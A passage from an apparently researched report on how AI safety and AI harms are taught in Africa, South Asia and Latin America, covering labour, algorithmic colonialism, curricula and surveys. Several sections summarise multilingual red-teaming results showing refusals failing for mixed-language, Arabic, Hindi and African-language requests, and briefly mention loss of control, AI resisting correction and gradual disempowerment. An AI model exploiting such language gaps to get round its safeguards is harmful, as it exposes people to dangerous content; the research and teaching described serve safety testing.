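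AI also harms people while it is being built. *The Exploited Labor Behind Artificial Intelligence*, published in *Noema*, reports that companies recruit workers from impoverished populations and pay some of them as little as $1.46 an hour after tax. Its writers include a former Amazon delivery driver and a researcher who has worked closely with data workers. Abungu and colleagues also wrote about such workers, but mainly because governments could use the industry's need for them to influence how companies build AI. The *Noema* article argues for better treatment for the workers themselves, and that AI ethics should prioritise supporting their organising across borders.

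Students can agree that these harms matter without accepting any prediction about future AI, which is an advantage in a classroom. A student who dismisses the risk of human extinction can still see what is wrong with a camera that singles out builders.

The rest of the case is that whoever writes a course decides which examples come first, whose complaints count as risks and who appears as an expert. The list of threats in BlueDot's introductory course, for example, leaves out discrimination and working conditions. A student in Nairobi who takes the course learns its writers' priorities along with its facts, and may not recognize them as priorities.

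A course that starts with present harms can go on to cover other risks. It could start with the lending app, for example, and cover engineered pandemics by week six.

### Algorithmic colonialism

Birhane uses "algorithmic colonialism" to describe the power that large Western technology companies gain over social, political and cultural life in non-Western countries by controlling their digital infrastructure. These companies seek profit and present their products as solutions to social problems, whereas governments usually led traditional colonialism and used force.

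One of Birhane's examples is Facebook's 2016 announcement that it would map the population density of most of Africa using satellite images, population data and computer vision. The company described the project as humanitarian aid and a way to connect people. Birhane objects that Facebook gave itself the authority to decide what counts as knowledge about the continent's population, and sees the project as repeating an old colonial claim to know what Africans need.

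Birhane also argues that imported technology often doesn't suit local conditions. The clearest example, which does not involve AI, is breast cancer screening. Mammograms reduce deaths from breast cancer in rich countries, but a comparative study found them ineffective in sub-Saharan Africa, where patients are younger, arrive with more advanced disease and have fewer treatments available. Self-examination and examination by a clinician work better there. Hospitals could make the same mistake if they buy foreign diagnostic software without checking that it suits local conditions.

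The argument also concerns dependence on foreign technology. Birhane quotes an estimate that Nigeria imports 90% of the software it uses, which leaves local firms to write add-ons for foreign packages. Profits go abroad too. When Birhane wrote, the British company Vodafone controlled 40% of Safaricom, the Kenyan telecoms company, while the Kenyan state held 35%. Two of Kenya's most prominent lending apps, Branch and Tala, operated from California. Birhane claims that lending apps make their money by keeping the poorest borrowers in debt.

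Birhane criticizes a business model, not AI itself or all AI from the West. She praises an AI model that a Kenyan researcher and her team developed to spot early disease in cassava plants, and says that good data could expose gender inequality in Ethiopia.

The word "colonialism" is open to dispute, since nobody forces Kenyans to install a lending app and some borrowers surely find the loans useful. But a class can use the argument without settling whether the word fits. Students can find out who owns a lender, what data its app collects and where a borrower can complain, and they can interview people who have borrowed from it.

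Birhane welcomes the variety of ways people teach responsible AI and warns that a single framework for every culture would impose one worldview. That is an argument against both a standard course from London and one for the whole of Africa.

### Gebru, Torres and the ideas behind AGI

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres criticise the thinking behind catastrophic-risk courses as well as their contents. Gebru is a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). According to TIME, DAIR studies the AI industry's dependence on poorly paid workers, many of them in the Global South, and the ideological roots of the attempt to build AGI. Torres worked within longtermism for many years before turning against it.

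Gebru and Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements. Torres goes through them in Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, the transcript of a public conversation with Gebru:

- **Transhumanism** aims to enhance human beings radically through technology.
- **Extropianism** was the first organised transhumanist movement.
- **Singularitarianism** expects an intelligence explosion.
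- **Cosmism** looks forward to colonising space and re-engineering the universe.
- **Rationalism** tries to improve how people reason.
- **Effective altruism and longtermism** are the movements that paid for and shaped much of the teaching in the previous section.

DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* summarises a paper by Gebru and Torres. They argue that much of the drive to build AGI has its roots in twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. In their view, racism, ableism and other eugenicist attitudes remain widespread in the movement, so the systems it builds harm marginalised groups and concentrate power. They also argue that the language of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" helps the builders avoid accountability.

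The historical link is transhumanism. In the *Truthdig* conversation, Torres explains that early eugenicists tried to change populations by controlling who had children, and that some of them developed the idea of going beyond the human species. From the 1970s, genetic engineering and other new technologies seemed to offer a way to do it. Torres adds that people who want to speed AI up and people who fear it will kill everyone mostly imagine the same ideal future, but disagree about how likely the disaster is. If Torres is right, a safety course is a poor place to look for criticism of the AGI project, since its authors may share the project's goals.

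Gebru's complaint is partly about money. More than ten years before the conversation, an acquaintance who had been to an effective altruism conference told Gebru that work on superintelligence mattered more than anything else. The acquaintance reasoned that even a minuscule chance of extinction outweighed other problems because so many people might live in the future. Gebru thought this ridiculous but could ignore it, since few people in AI took it seriously. Later, people with such views came to control a great deal of funding, and Gebru cites the hundreds of millions of dollars Anthropic received from effective altruists. In *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’*, Gebru (2022) blamed the movement for driving the field's research agenda and a race to spread harmful systems.

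Their paper also contains an engineering argument, which would probably suit a course better than the history. Engineers can use standard methods to test a system built for a specific task. Gebru and Torres say nobody can properly test an undefined system such as AGI for safety, so they question whether anyone should build one.

Torres's moral criticism in the *Truthdig* conversation includes an attack on a thought experiment in which torturing one person for 50 years is judged better than giving a vast number of people a barely noticeable eye irritation. *Asterisk*'s *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* replies that such repugnant cases are not unique to effective altruists, since moral philosophers discuss them routinely.

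A more basic difficulty is that the history of an idea does not settle whether it is true. A student could accept every link that Gebru and Torres draw and still worry that AI will help someone make a pathogen. Abungu and colleagues argue from Kenya for work on catastrophic risk by discussing data centres and treaties, without relying on transhumanism. The history is more useful for explaining why some subjects have money and course materials and others do not. AlgorithmWatch, a European advocacy group, makes that narrower complaint in *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025). It takes long-term risks seriously but says longtermism and effective altruism receive "outsized resources" because they suit Silicon Valley's ambitions.

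In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) of the University of Tunis directly disputes two widely read predictions that superintelligent AI will almost certainly destroy humanity or make it obsolete within a decade. Arguments on either side depend on what AI can do at the time of writing, so a course that uses them needs to update its readings often.

### Courses that begin with rights and power

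The most developed examples are African. The Global Center on AI Governance, a think tank, runs three certificate courses with South African universities, according to its *Annual Report 2025/2026* (2026).

*AI, Ethics and Policy in Africa* is the five-week course at the University of Cape Town mentioned earlier. The Center and the university's Ethics Lab ran it twice in 2025, with more applicants than places both times. The Center paid for five African women to attend. *AI and Human Rights in Africa*, a one-week intensive course with the University of Pretoria's Centre for Human Rights, ran for the second time in October 2025. Students examine how AI affects democracy, privacy, gender equity and children's rights, what companies owe the people they affect, and how people harmed by AI systems can get redress. *The Economics of AI in Africa*, at the University of the Witwatersrand, began in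 early 2026. Its ten lectures cover markets, labour and power.

Former students can also publish essays in a collection named after the palaver tree, where communities in many parts of Africa traditionally meet to discuss their affairs.

The Center says its courses and training programmes have reached more than 150 researchers, policymakers and innovators. It planned the first cohort of its free online course, *Introduction to Responsible AI*, for 200 people, but raised the limit after heavy demand, and over 1,000 registered. The course covers law, ethics and governance, with particular attention to global inequality, harms to women, and African policy. The registrations show interest in this material, but not how many people finished the course.

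Canadian and British public bodies fund the Center's main projects, and the economics course first ran as a fully funded programme in partnership with Google. This does not prove that any funder influenced the teaching, but students who have learned to ask who pays and who benefits can reasonably ask the same about their own course.

The certificate courses are mainly for adults with professional or academic interests, but Adedeji and colleagues want teaching to begin in primary school. Their framework has six guiding principles: local agency, ethics as a foundation, teaching in several languages, respect for local knowledge, equity, and citizenship that includes criticism of AI. It divides the content into basic concepts, data literacy, ethical and social questions, and creative or civic projects. Throughout, pupils practise recognising AI, questioning data, evaluating outputs, reasoning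 about ethics, and acting responsibly.

| School years | What pupils learn about AI | Ethical focus | Equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Patterns, sorting and rules; how people differ from machines | Honesty, sharing, care for others | None |
| 4–6 | Data and simple algorithms, with examples from farming, weather and language | Fair rules, privacy, whose data it is | A shared device |
| 7–9 | Machine learning in outline; chatbots, image and speech tools | Bias and stereotypes; who benefits and who suffers | A shared device, sometimes online |
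| 10–12 | Supervised learning, generative models, evaluation, limits of AI | Accountability, algorithmic colonialism, environmental and labour costs | Regular access to devices |

Ubuntu, an African philosophy often summed up as "I am because we are", changes what the usual ethical principles mean. Privacy, for instance, normally concerns one person's consent, but under Ubuntu it also covers what a family or community knows about itself. A pupil who uploads a recording of a grandmother's remedies may therefore need more than the grandmother's permission.

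No school has tried the framework as part of the project, and Adedeji and colleagues call it a hypothesis. They plan to test it in three stages. First, 30 to 40 experts would comment on it in two rounds, revising their views in between. Then at least 600 teachers in six or more countries would answer a survey. Finally, 12 to 20 schools in three or four countries would teach the material for a term.

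Preparing teachers may be the hardest part of the plan. It allows two or three days of training for those who take the youngest classes, and five to seven days plus mentoring for those who take years 7 to 9. That seems short for someone who has to explain machine learning, lead a debate on bias and translate both into a local language. In Kenya, about 35% of the schools in a 2024 survey had a working internet connection, but internet access is a smaller obstacle because the youngest classes need no devices.

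The content for every age group omits catastrophic risk. A pupil could finish year 12 able to discuss data labellers' working conditions without having heard that some researchers fear losing control of AI. BlueDot's introductory course has the opposite gap.

Organisations in India and Latin America also approach AI through rights and local experience. In an essay published in December 2025, Tattle, an Indian group that works on digital safety, objected that most safety work concerns English-language models and their English-speaking users. Tattle asks who gets to decide which human values an AI system should follow, whether the companies that pay for it, the governments where it operates, or the people who live with the results. The group also doubts that developers can fix a biased model just by adding more varied data. A teacher could build a lesson on the essay's closing questions about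 what a community considers non-negotiable and whether anyone can make a model from the Global North safe for a place its designers never considered. Digital Futures Lab in India, Derechos Digitales in Latin America and the Global Center all belong to the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI, which supports community-led assessments of AI harms.

### What learners already know

Much of the public has barely heard of AI. *Beyond the hype* (Junck, Maliti and colleagues, 2025) reports nationally representative results from questions the Global Center designed for the 2024/25 South African Social Attitudes Survey. The survey interviewed 3,095 people aged 16 and over.

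According to the Center's annual report, about two-thirds of South Africans have a very limited grasp of the term "AI". *One in three South Africans have never heard of AI* (2025), a University of Cape Town summary by members of the survey team, reports that 37% had never heard of AI and another 36% knew very little about it. The total, 73%, is higher than the annual report's figure. On either figure, most adults in one of Africa's richer countries would struggle with even the start of a course on AI risk.

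For these learners, discrimination by algorithm is nearly as abstract as superintelligence. A teacher would first have to explain that software recommends the videos on a phone, sets the terms of a loan or picks a face out of a crowd. Present harms have the advantage here because the same examples can explain both what AI is and what can go wrong with it. People in the survey already worried about data privacy and what children see on social media, and they wanted human oversight of AI. They also hoped that AI would improve health care and create jobs, so a course that only listed harms might lose their interest.

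Research on public campaigns also supports using familiar examples. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that people find it hard to engage with extinction because they avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and see no connection to their own lives. In tests of different messages, concern about AI rose when the message dealt with jobs, relationships or mental health. Campaigns try to raise concern, and a message can do that very well while giving a poor picture of the risks. But a course should also help students judge how much concern is justified.

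### Whether catastrophic risk crowds out present harms

A 2023 editorial in *Nature* made the familiar complaint that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. *Big bang, low bar*, an academic reply, quotes the editorial's advice to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The reply also cites a *Washington Post* article from the following week, in which critics complained that students at Stanford and other elite American universities obsessed over one kind of catastrophe and neglected the rest.

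Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about extinction, immediate harms or the benefits of AI, while a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. The later experiments also asked how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how much they would matter.

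Readers of the extinction headlines rated AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe than the control group did, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and 0.25 in June. Their belief that AI could cause immediate harm also rose, by 0.18 points in February and by a smaller amount in June that could have been chance. In every group in the June study, people considered immediate harms more likely than catastrophe.

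In one contrary result from May, readers of the extinction headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction for the large number of tests, the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.051, against the usual threshold of 0.05). The larger June study found no such drop, so the May result may well have been due to chance, though a critic would want to see it repeated.

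In the University of Zurich's announcement of the study, Hoes concludes only that people can talk about distant dangers without necessarily losing sight of current ones. The study is good evidence against the strongest version of the complaint, that any mention of extinction makes people care less about bias.

The experiments are much weaker evidence about students in Lagos or Lima. The American and British participants came from an online survey platform and were already worried about immediate harms, and reading the headlines did not reduce that concern. Someone who has never heard of AI has no such concern yet. If the first account they hear is about extinction, it may shape how they understand everything they learn later, or it may make them curious enough to learn about immediate harms too. The experiments cannot distinguish between these possibilities. They also measured opinions immediately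 after a few minutes of reading, whereas a fellowship can last months and end with a career plan.

People can take both present harms and extinction seriously, but the two may still compete for money because a grant can be spent only once. Some evidence suggests that funding for present harms continued after extinction became front-page news in spring 2023. That August, for example, the Ford Foundation made new grants to DAIR and to the Algorithmic Justice League, an American group that campaigns against biased AI. In Africa, the Global Center's main funding comes from development budgets, while effective altruist donors pay for many of the catastrophic-risk programmes. Those donors might not have funded a human rights course in Pretoria even if extinction had never come up. The complaint is more plausible where one body has to choose between present harms and catastrophic risks, such as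 a government with a single budget for AI research.

Class time is the most direct trade-off, since an hour on interpretability cannot also be an hour on biometric identity cards. But the loss depends on what students would otherwise have done. The reading groups in Delhi and Buenos Aires meet outside assessed hours and probably replace free time or other clubs. At a college that allows one session on the risks of AI, the choice of subject matters a lot. Most of the Indian engineering syllabi that Mittal and colleagues examined have no substantive AI ethics content to displace. Technical material with no discussion of risk is presumably the stronger competitor for time in those courses. Comparing timetables from before and after a course added catastrophic risk would test the claim properly.

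Some African researchers see concern for present harms and concern for future disasters as compatible. At a Global Center webinar in September 2025, which Research ICT Africa reported, Darlington Akogo of the company minoHealth AI described using an AI agent without safeguards to design toxic substances, and argued that nobody should wait for an attack before acting. Scott Timcke of Research ICT Africa agreed that the danger was serious and added that "AI safety without justice is just safety for some". Akogo's argument is a problem for any course that relies on local experience alone, because students cannot learn from the victims of a disaster that has not happened yet.

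### Gradual disempowerment

BlueDot's students can choose gradual disempowerment as one of their four threats, and this topic may be a way to teach both concerns together. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that humanity could lose control of its future without any AI system seizing power. Economies, states and cultures have served people tolerably well partly because employers needed workers, governments needed taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and culture depended on people to create and pass on ideas. If AI does more of this work at lower cost, institutions will have less reason to respond to what people want.

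Losses in one area can also cause losses in another. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of the money on lobbying, which makes it harder for voters to slow the change. Each step may look sensible to the person taking it, but the result could still be a permanent loss of human influence, which Kulveit and colleagues regard as an existential catastrophe. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, whom Hoes and Gilardi cite for the point that the two kinds of risk can coexist, similarly distinguishes sudden AI catastrophes from ones that build up from smaller harms.

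A teacher could start with a Kenyan borrower who is refused a loan by an app and can't find anyone to appeal to. The class could then ask what would happen if the tax office, the courts and most employers worked the same way. Students in Nigeria or Angola could compare a government funded by AI revenue with one that is funded by oil and needs little from its taxpayers. Much of this is close to Birhane's account of dependence on distant companies, but looks further into the future.

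Kulveit and colleagues worry that people in general will lose influence to AI systems, while Birhane worries about particular people losing it to other people, and would point out that most Africans already had no say over Facebook's map. Gradual disempowerment also does not cover engineered pathogens or a sudden loss of control, so a course based on it would still need separate lessons on those. Because it is a forecast, students who distrust forecasts will have to be persuaded of it. They can check some of its early steps themselves, such as which jobs are disappearing in their city and whether anyone at the bank still has the authority to overrule the software.

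## The view that regions should build a safety field of their own

Some researchers in Africa, South Asia and Latin America accept much of the safety agenda that formed in Britain and the United States, but do not want to teach it unchanged. They want each region to build its own field, with local courses and researchers, around questions that people there can answer better than people in Berkeley or London.

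### Fit in, build parallel or reshape

In 2026 a Brazilian researcher mapped AI safety work in Latin America and sorted it into three approaches. "Fit in" means sending talented people to existing laboratories, fellowships and think tanks in richer countries. "Build parallel" means developing local models and computing facilities, on the theory that a country cannot shape what it does not own. "Reshape" means adapting foreign methods to local conditions and producing something that people elsewhere can also use.

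The researcher prefers reshaping and calls it *antropofagia*, the Portuguese word for cannibalism. Brazilian modernists used the word in the 1920s for their approach to European culture, which they wanted to eat and digest rather than copy or refuse. The poet Oswald de Andrade summed up the approach as "Tupi or not Tupi", a pun on *Hamlet* that uses the name of an indigenous people of Brazil.

The postures would lead to different courses. A student learning to fit in needs BlueDot's reading list and advice on applying abroad. A student helping to build a parallel system needs to know how to collect text in Quechua and train a model on it. A course in reshaping might start with red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave so that its developers can fix it, and have students do it in a language the method's inventors don't speak.

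The map's main example of building in parallel is LatamGPT, an open model coordinated by the Chilean centre CENIA and trained on regional text in Spanish, Portuguese and indigenous languages. The Brazilian researcher found no systematic safety tests of it. A region that owns its model still needs people who can check it, so building in parallel also creates work for safety students.

A regional field can also use "safety" in its narrow sense. *LANAIS Latin American Network for AI Safety kick off* announces a network whose goals include raising awareness of alignment and giving career advice suited to Latin America. The announcement argues that a regional focus helps people deal with local political realities and cooperate with neighbours who share their languages and history.

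Still, regional loyalty alone doesn't justify a separate safety field. There also have to be safety problems that outsiders are bad at finding, local people who can study them with the equipment they have, and somebody with influence who will use the results.

### An African agenda

*Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed version of this view for Africa. Its 25 contributors think Africa's colonial history and its current position between American and Chinese technology companies give African governments good reason to want control over their own digital infrastructure. The contributors include Abungu, who argued that Global South countries could influence catastrophic risk, and Timcke, who warned against safety without justice.

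They use the Global Center on AI Governance's broad definition of AI safety but limit it to frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models. Their examples go beyond that limit, since police cameras with facial recognition in Uganda and predatory lending hardly depend on a frontier model.

Segun and colleagues take their three categories of risk from the *International AI Safety Report 2025* and fill them with African cases:

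- **Malicious use** includes altered audio clips in Kenya's 2022 election, scams in Ghana in which criminals use deepfakes to pose as relatives who need mobile money, and sexual images of women made without their consent.
- **Malfunction** includes a diagnostic tool that stops during a power cut, and moderation software that failed to flag hate speech during Ethiopia's Tigray war.
- **Systemic risks** come from AI's wider effects on society. Call-centre workers may lose their jobs to chatbots, data centres may compete with farms for water, and discarded hardware may end up in places like the Agbogbloshie dump in Accra.

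This is a modest example of reshaping, since a teacher could use the international report and the African paper side by side. The power cut is a good case for a class, because a test in a well-supplied laboratory would probably miss it.

Segun and colleagues used the Global Index on Responsible AI, which the Global Center runs, to measure what African states were doing. The index covered three kinds of evidence on "safety, accuracy and reliability": government frameworks, government actions, and work by organisations outside government. Of 41 African countries, 11 (26.8%) had at least one kind, and only Kenya had all three.

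That is a low bar, since one policy document was enough to clear it. But the researchers collected the evidence between November 2021 and November 2023, so the count misses later work, including the draft policy framework that South Africa published in 2024. The count is also weak evidence about teaching, because a country could have several university courses on AI risk and still score zero if the index's researchers did not find them.

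The paper proposes policy based on human rights, an African AI safety institute, public education about AI, an early-warning system for deepfakes and disinformation with tests in at least 25 African languages, and a yearly African Union forum. The education proposal covers everyone from schoolchildren to policymakers. It calls for free online courses without jargon and in several languages, and for lessons on AI risks in existing science and technology classes at schools, universities and vocational colleges. Civil society groups would run campaigns for particular sectors and teach people to question what they see online.

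Adding to existing classes is sensible where a new subject would take years to approve. But the proposal gives no costs, teaching hours or plan for training teachers, all of which Adedeji and colleagues found they had to work out for their school framework. The early-warning system may be easier to turn into teaching, because someone has to collect and label examples in Oromo or Swahili, and students who speak those languages could learn a good deal by doing it.

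### Safeguards outside English

Language is the strongest example of a safety problem that outsiders are badly placed to study. Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026) records a case that Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation gave at an event. When a pregnant woman's waters break, speakers of some local languages use a phrase that translates as "thrown away water". A health chatbot that interprets the phrase literally could miss an emergency.

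Refusals can fail too. *Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide*, whose lead researcher is at IIT Kharagpur in India, draws on four earlier studies by the same group. In one, harmful requests succeeded about 9% of the time in English, about 69% when the wording mixed two languages, and above 90% in some Arabic and Hindi cases. In another, when researchers edited a model to fix a factual error in English, the correction often failed to appear in Hindi, Tamil or Kannada. In a third, models with acceptable scores for toxic language still gave answers that local people judged insensitive or harmful.

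A larger test of newer models gives a less alarming picture. Akinode, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TukaBench*, put harmful requests to 16 models in English and in African languages. These are the averages for English and for six of the seven African languages:

| What the model did | English | African languages |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | 78.1% | 62.7% |
| Gave a harmful answer | 15.8% | 17.2% |
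| Did neither, usually because it misunderstood | 6.1% | 20.1% |

Refusals fell by about 15 percentage points, but misunderstandings rose by almost as much. These models presumably misunderstand some ordinary questions in Yoruba or Amharic too, so poor service may be a bigger everyday problem than misuse. Akinode and colleagues also found that mixing English with an African language reduced misunderstanding without consistently producing more harmful answers, so the jump from 9% to 69% does not hold for mixed languages in general. The two projects used different models, languages and tests, and either result could change with the next model release.

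Averages hide large differences between models. GPT-5.2 gave harmful answers to 9.3% of the African-language requests, compared with 23.5% for the older GPT-4o. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and relatively cheap model, gave harmful answers to 13.9% of requests in English and 32.6% in African languages. That increase is worrying because a clinic or start-up with little money is more likely to choose a cheap model.

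Researchers usually have another AI model label the answers, because there are too many for people to read. This method is least reliable in the languages where the tests matter most. Akinode and colleagues had three native speakers label a sample, and the main AI judge agreed with their majority 80% of the time in Swahili but only 57% in Amharic. With errors of that size, the small rise in harmful answers could easily be noise. The low agreement also means that an Amharic speaker with some training can do labelling that a frontier laboratory cannot yet automate well.

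The Brazilian researcher's favourite example of reshaping is MiJaBench, a set of 43,961 test prompts in English and Portuguese from the Federal University of Goiás. *Safety Is Not Universal* (Brito, Rios and colleagues, 2026) used it to test 14 models and found that they protect some groups better than others from requests for hateful content. Within a single model, the refusal rate varied by up to 42% depending on which of 16 groups the request attacked. In English, models refused attacks on Black people 12.3 percentage points more often than their average, and attacks on disabled people 8.1 points less often. Larger models generally refused more requests but protected groups less evenly.

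Portuguese produced a similar ranking with smaller gaps, at 4.9 points above average for Black people and 4.1 below for disabled people. MiJaBench therefore shows that safeguards protect some groups more than others. It does not show that safeguards are simply weaker in Portuguese, although people who cite it as proof of a language gap may give that impression. The Brazilian team could check the differences between groups in a second language because it had native Portuguese hate-speech data.

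### Doing this work with little computing power

A university can teach all of this without training a large model. *Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide* offers an agenda for students with limited computing power that starts with testing existing models in local languages. The human check in *TukaBench* suggests a workable size for a class exercise. It covered 1,500 answers, from five models given 50 prompts in each of six languages. If three people labeled every answer, each student in a class of 30 would label 150.

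As with the clinic chatbot, students could check everyday medical answers first, then try a small, supervised set of requests that a model ought to refuse. Each student would label every answer as a refusal, a harmful reply or a misunderstanding before seeing anyone else's labels. Students would probably learn the most from their disagreements, because they would have to explain why an answer that looks polite in translation is insulting or dangerous to the person who receives it.

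Tests made only by translating American prompts would miss some of this. Akinode and colleagues found more failures when prompts referred to African places and institutions. Such tests would also miss a problem that Chenai Chair of the Masakhane African Language Hub described at the event where Sibande spoke. Chair warned that a farming-advice tool with a male voice could increase violence against women in places with high gender inequality, presumably because a husband may object to a strange man's voice on his wife's phone.

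In another exercise, students find a factual error that a developer has corrected in English and check whether the correction also works in Tamil or Kannada. The exercise involves no harmful material, and students need a phone or a shared computer to do it. It gives them a result that the developer may not have.

More advanced students could try to make a model safer. One method in *Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide* adjusts only the parts of a network most closely linked to harmful answers in each language, about 3% of the model's parameters (the numbers set during training). This improved safety in all ten languages tested without reducing general ability.

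Brito and colleagues tried to repair a model with about a billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards and manageable on one good graphics card. They trained it on pairs of answers, one harmful and one a refusal, to prefer the refusal. None of the training examples concerned Native Americans, yet the model's refusal rate for attacks on that group rose from 32% to 73%. The training appears to have generalised, but the team did not test harmless prompts, so the model may partly have learned to refuse too much. A student could check that in an afternoon or two and would learn why a better safety score does not always mean a better system.

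Reading hateful or dangerous material can upset people. The Goiás team had approval from its university's ethics committee, warned its annotators about the content and let them skip items or stop. A class would need the same arrangements and rules about who can see the prompts.

### The African Hub's plans and its teaching so far

The University of Cape Town and the Global Center launched the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security on 28 September 2025 (Julius, 2025, *UCT leads global conversation on AI safety*). Canadian and British public money funds the hub through the AI for Development (AI4D) programme. *AI4D expands to address safety, peace, security and social impact of AI*, an announcement by the Canadian funder IDRC, describes the hub as the newest in a network of AI laboratories at African public universities.

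The most ambitious part of the Hub's teaching is a pair of honours courses. One is an interdisciplinary course on safety, peace and security in Africa, and the other is a mathematics and applied mathematics course on technical AI safety. In South Africa, honours is usually a one-year degree after a three-year bachelor's, so these students would have far more time than those on a five-week certificate. But UCT AI Initiative's *About the Hub* lists both courses, along with most of the Hub's other teaching, under "Planned Programs & Training".

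| Activity | Intended for | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Interdisciplinary honours course | Honours students in Cape Town | Planned |
| Technical AI safety honours course | Honours students in mathematics | Planned |
| Free online teaching materials | AI4D laboratories across Africa | Planned |
| Red-teaming workshops | Professionals | Planned |
| AI diplomacy curriculum | African policymakers | Planned |
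| Hackathons, four a year | Students and others | Planned |
| Learning circles on AI harms to women | Community organisations | Under way in 2025/26 |
| Master's fellowship in AI governance and harm mapping | Master's students | Applications closed by August 2026 |

The Global Center on AI Governance's annual report describes the learning circles. Community groups help build a list of the ways AI harms women, which the Hub wants to use to track cases and find gaps in policy. The fellowship covers a similar subject and is listed among the later news items on the page of the UCT AI Initiative's *UCT leads global conversation on AI safety* (2025).

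UCT AI Initiative's *Impact & Outcomes* lists training for at least 20 researchers from at least seven countries, at least six publications, and influence on policy in at least two countries. These figures read more like targets than achievements, because they are all minimums and it names neither the countries nor the publications. The training figure may just count the 15 honours places, four master's places and one PhD place that the Hub also advertises, which add up to 20.

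People have already taken the Global Center's certificate courses and free online course, but these are separate from the Hub's curriculum and mostly cover rights, ethics and policy. If the technical honours course goes ahead as described, it would fill a much bigger gap. A published syllabus would show how much of the course covers alignment and how much covers ordinary software reliability.

### The Global South Network for Trustworthy AI

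Fifteen organisations launched this network on 20 February 2026 at the India AI Impact Summit. Its founding partners include Digital Futures Lab and a centre at IIT Madras in India, the Global Center in Africa, and ITS Rio in Brazil. The wider membership is less regional than the name suggests, since it includes a laboratory belonging to Cognizant, an American technology company.

Urvashi Aneja, the founder of Digital Futures Lab, called the network's work field-building. According to Digital Watch, Aneja announced five projects for the following year:

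- tests of how well AI works in several languages
- a classification of AI harms to women, to support better incident reports
- guidelines for governments that buy AI systems
- better methods of evaluation, with effects on jobs as the test case
- an assessment of whether AI tools meet the needs of doctors and other health workers.

The work on harms to women has moved furthest, through the learning circles that the Hub and the Global Center run. Results from the other four projects do not appear to be public yet, which is not surprising after less than a year. The network has not announced a course, and so far it is better evidence of shared intentions than of teaching. It will most likely contribute to education by producing material that others can teach from, especially if it publishes the language tests with instructions for using them.

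At the launch, Balaraman Ravindran of IIT Madras expressed concern that several AI safety networks were starting at once and said they needed to coordinate instead of competing. The Global Center is already a partner in both the Hub and the network. Shared staff can prevent duplication but can also make one group's work look like several separate efforts.

### What a broad definition can leave out

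One risk heading in Segun and colleagues' paper lists "loss of control" alongside militarisation and abuse. The text under it covers drones that kill civilians by accident, armed groups that capture weapons, mercenaries, and extremist propaganda. In most of these cases, people lose control of AI to other people. Neither this section nor any of the network's five projects addresses AI systems that resist correction or pursue goals nobody intended. A regional course on "AI safety" could therefore leave out this problem, as Adedeji and colleagues' school framework does.

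Supporters can reply that a regional field does not have to be broad in this way. Members of BAISH in Buenos Aires have published technical safety research on whether a model's written reasoning reveals what it is about to do, and on using debates between AI systems to help people supervise them. Most of that work came out of hackathons and workshops, without a permanent laboratory. The Cape Town mathematics course could take the same technical direction.

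Multilingual testing also bears on alignment, since a model that refuses a harmful request in English but complies in Hausa has training that did not carry over. But these tests check whether a model goes along with a person's harmful request. They provide little evidence about whether a system might develop aims of its own, so a course would have to teach that separately.

### Whether developers would listen

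Local tests may also change nothing, because a company can ignore a poor score in Chichewa if few of its paying customers speak the language. Amir Banifatemi, Cognizant's chief responsible AI officer, said at the network's launch that "there is no penalty of not being safe". Natasha Crampton of Microsoft raised the problem of scale, since careful work with communities is hard to repeat across thousands of languages. Africa alone has more than 2,000 languages, and Masakhane works on about 50.

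The best reply so far is a promise companies made in New Delhi. Abhishek Singh of the Indian government's AI Mission said at the launch that leading developers had agreed to share data on how people use their models and to support tests of performance in more languages. If they keep that promise, they will need tests that native speakers trust. Newer models' better results in *TukaBench* show that the problem can shrink, but general progress in language ability, rather than any local test, could explain the improvement.

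Governments could add some pressure as customers, which is why the network chose public purchasing as one of its projects. A health ministry that buys chatbots for every clinic can require a minimum test score in the languages its patients speak. A small country has less bargaining power, and it would still need trained people to run the test and recognise a misleading result.

A reader who had looked at early careers in Chile replied to the Latin American map that people often prefer local projects without a strong case for them, and that most of the best opportunities are in the United States, China, Britain or the EU. That may be good advice for one graduate with an offer from a London laboratory, but if everyone follows it, fewer people will be left to do local work, such as testing a clinic's chatbot in Quechua.

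The project by Akinode and colleagues both fits in and reshapes, in the Brazilian researcher's terms. They work mainly at institutions in Montreal and at Microsoft, but people in Nigeria wrote many of the original prompts and native speakers adapted them for each language. Students who train for this sort of work could contribute from home, although the people who label the answers may not get the same credit or pay as those who design the study.

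## The view that job skills come first, and what commercial bootcamps teach

Many governments in Africa, Asia and Latin America teach people about AI mainly to help them find work, and companies sell AI courses with the same promise. Supporters of this approach may accept that AI is dangerous, but they think people should learn to use and build it first and learn about the risks along the way. These programmes are far bigger than the non-profit fellowships and reading groups, so a short lesson on risk in one of them could reach more people than a whole non-profit course.

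### The case for skills first

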